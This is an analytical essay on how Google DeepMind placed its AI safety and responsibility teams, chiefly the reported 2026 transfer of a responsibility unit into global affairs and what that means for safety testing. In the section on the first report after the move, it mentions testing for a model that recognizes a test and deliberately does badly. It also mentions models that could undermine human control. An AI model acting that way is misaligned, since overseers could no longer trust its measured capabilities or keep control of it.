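The AGI Safety and Alignment team seems to have gained its role in Gemini's development by testing the models. In an August 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan summarized the team's work. One part of the team worked on alignment, including ways to supervise very capable models and understand how they work internally. The other part, called Frontier Safety, tested Gemini models for dangerous capabilities and developed the Frontier Safety Framework.

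This gave the long-term researchers a reason to deal regularly with the people who built Gemini. The three authors were pleased that a small team had led the work on a policy for all of Google, where many products depend on frontier models. Dragan also led the wider organization, which included both this team and a separate Gemini Safety team that handled safety training for current models. She could therefore move ideas, and probably people, between long-term research and the next release.

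The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in less than two years. Early in 2025 it advertised for research scientists and engineers, and encouraged strong software engineers with only some background in machine learning to apply. This was sensible because the team had to test unfinished models and needed people to keep the test software working. Like Huising's radiation staff, engineers who maintain this software also learn what is happening in the groups they serve.

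The leaders wrote these accounts themselves, partly to impress other researchers and attract applicants. The accounts show that the team had work to do on Gemini, but not whether a test result ever delayed a release.

By 2025, safety staff were presenting Google's plans alongside more senior colleagues. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Dragan, Shah, Legg and Four Flynn, a security executive, wrote that AGI could arrive within the coming years. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the framework's third version that September. Security, responsibility and safety research were all inside DeepMind at that time.

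### April 2024: closer to the models

Google made the first move two months after it paused Gemini's image generation because the model had produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, called the images "completely unacceptable".

In *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees, Pichai announced that the responsible AI teams in Google's Research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in testing. Pichai expected the changes to clarify responsibilities and improve the exchange of information between people working on models, products and users' problems.

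The same note moved all large-scale model building from Research to DeepMind. Leaving the responsible AI teams in Research would have separated them from the models they studied, so Google could have moved them without believing that such teams should generally sit close to model builders. Pichai mainly wanted to simplify decisions and help the company work faster, and he did not give the transferred teams any authority over releases.

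Even without such a right, working closely with developers can be valuable, because a team that hears about a model early can suggest better training data instead of a late filter. But the people who moved also got managers whose success depended on Gemini, a problem the note did not resolve.

### August 2026: into global affairs

Erin Woo first reported the second move in the Wall Street Journal, which had seen an internal email and message board discussions. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the reorganization to early September. The AI responsibility unit of about 90 people tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). King's title suggests she led the unit.

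According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, staff objected because they feared that their research would become less independent and that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. Without that knowledge, they might not ask the right research questions or notice new threats. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in DeepMind, but Google refused.

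Google replied that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The move was also part of a broader effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of the company. Google had praised closeness to the models in 2024, but by 2026 it meant closeness to other responsibility staff.

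Nobody has published a count of the people who objected, and employees who post on an internal message board during a reorganization are probably more worried than the rest. The refused transfer requests are harder to dismiss, because people who are willing to change jobs to avoid a new department have a strong reason to think it will hinder their work. Google may have refused the requests because the research teams had no vacancies, or because the unit would have been weaker in any department without its best-connected testers.

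The move is less unusual than it first appears, because global affairs had housed a review team before and some of DeepMind's own safety staff have worked under an executive with political duties. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, an article from early 2024, the Responsible Innovation team belonged to the global affairs division's compliance office and checked projects against the AI Principles. Stanford's profile *Tom Lue* describes him as a DeepMind vice president who oversees legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams.

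The first precedent, the Responsible Innovation team, is discouraging. By early 2024 it had lost its leader, and Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. The small team's place in global affairs had not protected it, although its position in compliance presumably kept it some distance from the product groups.

### A new head of DeepMind

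Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since cofounding it, gave up its daily management a few weeks before the responsibility unit moved. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would become chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge of DeepMind, including Gemini's development and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai.

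Google was under commercial pressure at the time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several top researchers had left for competitors. Insider.gr's *Google*, relaying a Financial Times report, says that control of Google's AI work was shifting from London to Silicon Valley and that the company wanted to turn a scientific research culture into a business built on AI products. Kavukcuoglu had already moved to California. Any safety staff who stayed in London were now farther from the people who run Gemini, even if their department had not changed.

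There is no public evidence that Hassabis had kept the responsibility unit in DeepMind or that he opposed its transfer. The order of events fits the explanation that the unit was moved because it had lost him as a sponsor, and Sutskever's fall at OpenAI shows that a sponsor can matter. But his change of role and the transfer could also have been parts of a single plan that he supported. He continues to advise DeepMind's leaders, and he wrote that he wanted more time to help AGI go well for humanity.

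The AGI Safety and Alignment team is a separate case. Its 2024 summary named Legg as its executive sponsor, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis announced a change in his role. Their messages did not mention the safety or responsibility teams. The decisive facts would be who proposed the unit's transfer, whether Hassabis had a say, and whether Kavukcuoglu wanted the unit to stay.

### The first report after the move

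Google continued testing for dangerous capabilities when the unit moved in early September. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes 12 pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Those pages cover tests by outsiders and the possibility that the model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. But much of this testing probably took place before the move, so the report provides little evidence of how well the new arrangement works.

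The newsletter thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the report's 217-page length but found the report frustrating. Many scores came without the information readers would need to interpret them. Google also switched which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. The newsletter makes similar complaints about other developers, and product groups also like flattering comparisons, so these problems may not reflect the influence of a public affairs department, even if someone who distrusts the move might see it there.

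Ordinary records would provide better evidence. Google could check how many days the testers waited for each new version of a model before and after September, how often engineers answered their questions, and how many of the 90 people left within a year. It has little reason to publish these figures, but an outside auditor could ask for them.

### Which jobs need to be close

The unit's staff worried that they would no longer be able to see how Gemini was being developed, but losing that access would harm some kinds of safety work much more than others. The 2026 framework gives a fairly good idea of what each kind requires.

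| Job | What the staff need | Likely effect of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a model could help make a biological weapon | A nearly finished model, outside experts, enough time | Small, if someone guarantees access |
| Study a chatbot's psychological effects | User data and early knowledge of product plans | Moderate |
| Judge whether AI is speeding up Google's own research | Detailed knowledge of how its researchers work | Large |
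| Check risky uses of a model inside the company | Knowledge of unreleased models and who is using them | Large |
| Decide whether the evidence is good enough for a release | All the evidence, and no fear of the product group | Possibly helpful |

The work that is hardest to do from a separate department is also becoming more important. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) still treated misalignment as an exploratory subject and set no criteria for accepting the risk. The 2026 version requires staff to assess this risk periodically once Google cannot rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. These assessments include high-risk uses inside the company, which a tester in another department may not know about.

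If the AGI Safety and Alignment team stays in DeepMind and does most of this work, the damage could be limited. Biological testing is easier to do from outside DeepMind, since outside testers already do some of it. But even these tests depend on small pieces of information, such as a better way engineers have found to prompt the model, and an outside department learns of these only if someone thinks to tell it.

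### When distance makes a team independent

A safety team prevents harm only if it discovers a problem and reports it without softening the result. Suppose a team inside the research group discovers 80% of serious problems but reports only 70% of those clearly, because its managers want to release the model. Executives then get a clear warning about 56% of the problems. A team outside the research group that answers to an independent manager might discover only 50% but report 95% of those clearly, so executives would get a clear warning about 47.5%. The outside team would have to discover about 59% to match the inside team.

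If the distant team's new superior also dislikes bad news, the team might again report only 70% of what it finds. Executives would then hear clearly about 35% of the problems, the worst result of the three, because the team would have lost information without gaining independence. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the staff's two objections belong together. Less access would matter less if the new department made the unit more independent, but the staff expected it to make the unit less independent.

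The global affairs department does not have to ship Gemini, and its managers presumably depend less on launch dates than Kavukcuoglu does. On paper, this fits the separation that the European code of practice recommends. The department's lawyers may also be useful allies, as lawyers have been for responsible AI teams elsewhere.

But global affairs has its own interest in the results. Its staff have to persuade governments that Google handles AI responsibly and may need to argue against rules that would be expensive for the company. A finding that Gemini makes some users mentally ill, for example, would be awkward for them just before a hearing on chatbots. They might not suppress it, but they could ask for another study first or want to approve every sentence of the summary. No such case has become public. The department also has a reason to want accurate warnings early, since its staff would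 rather not learn about a problem with a Google product from an official.

Timnit Gebru's team was in Research, separate from the product groups, but it was not independent because it still needed Google's permission to publish. A team's independence depends on who can change its findings, cut its budget or dismiss its leader, and on what those people gain from a favorable result.

Google could reduce the harm without moving the unit back. It could guarantee that testers get each new model version within a few days, and keep some of them seated with Gemini's engineers. It could also let the unit send its findings directly to the AGI Futures Council, where Alphabet's directors would see them before global affairs or DeepMind edited them. The council can only make recommendations, but some of its members sit on the board that Pichai answers to.
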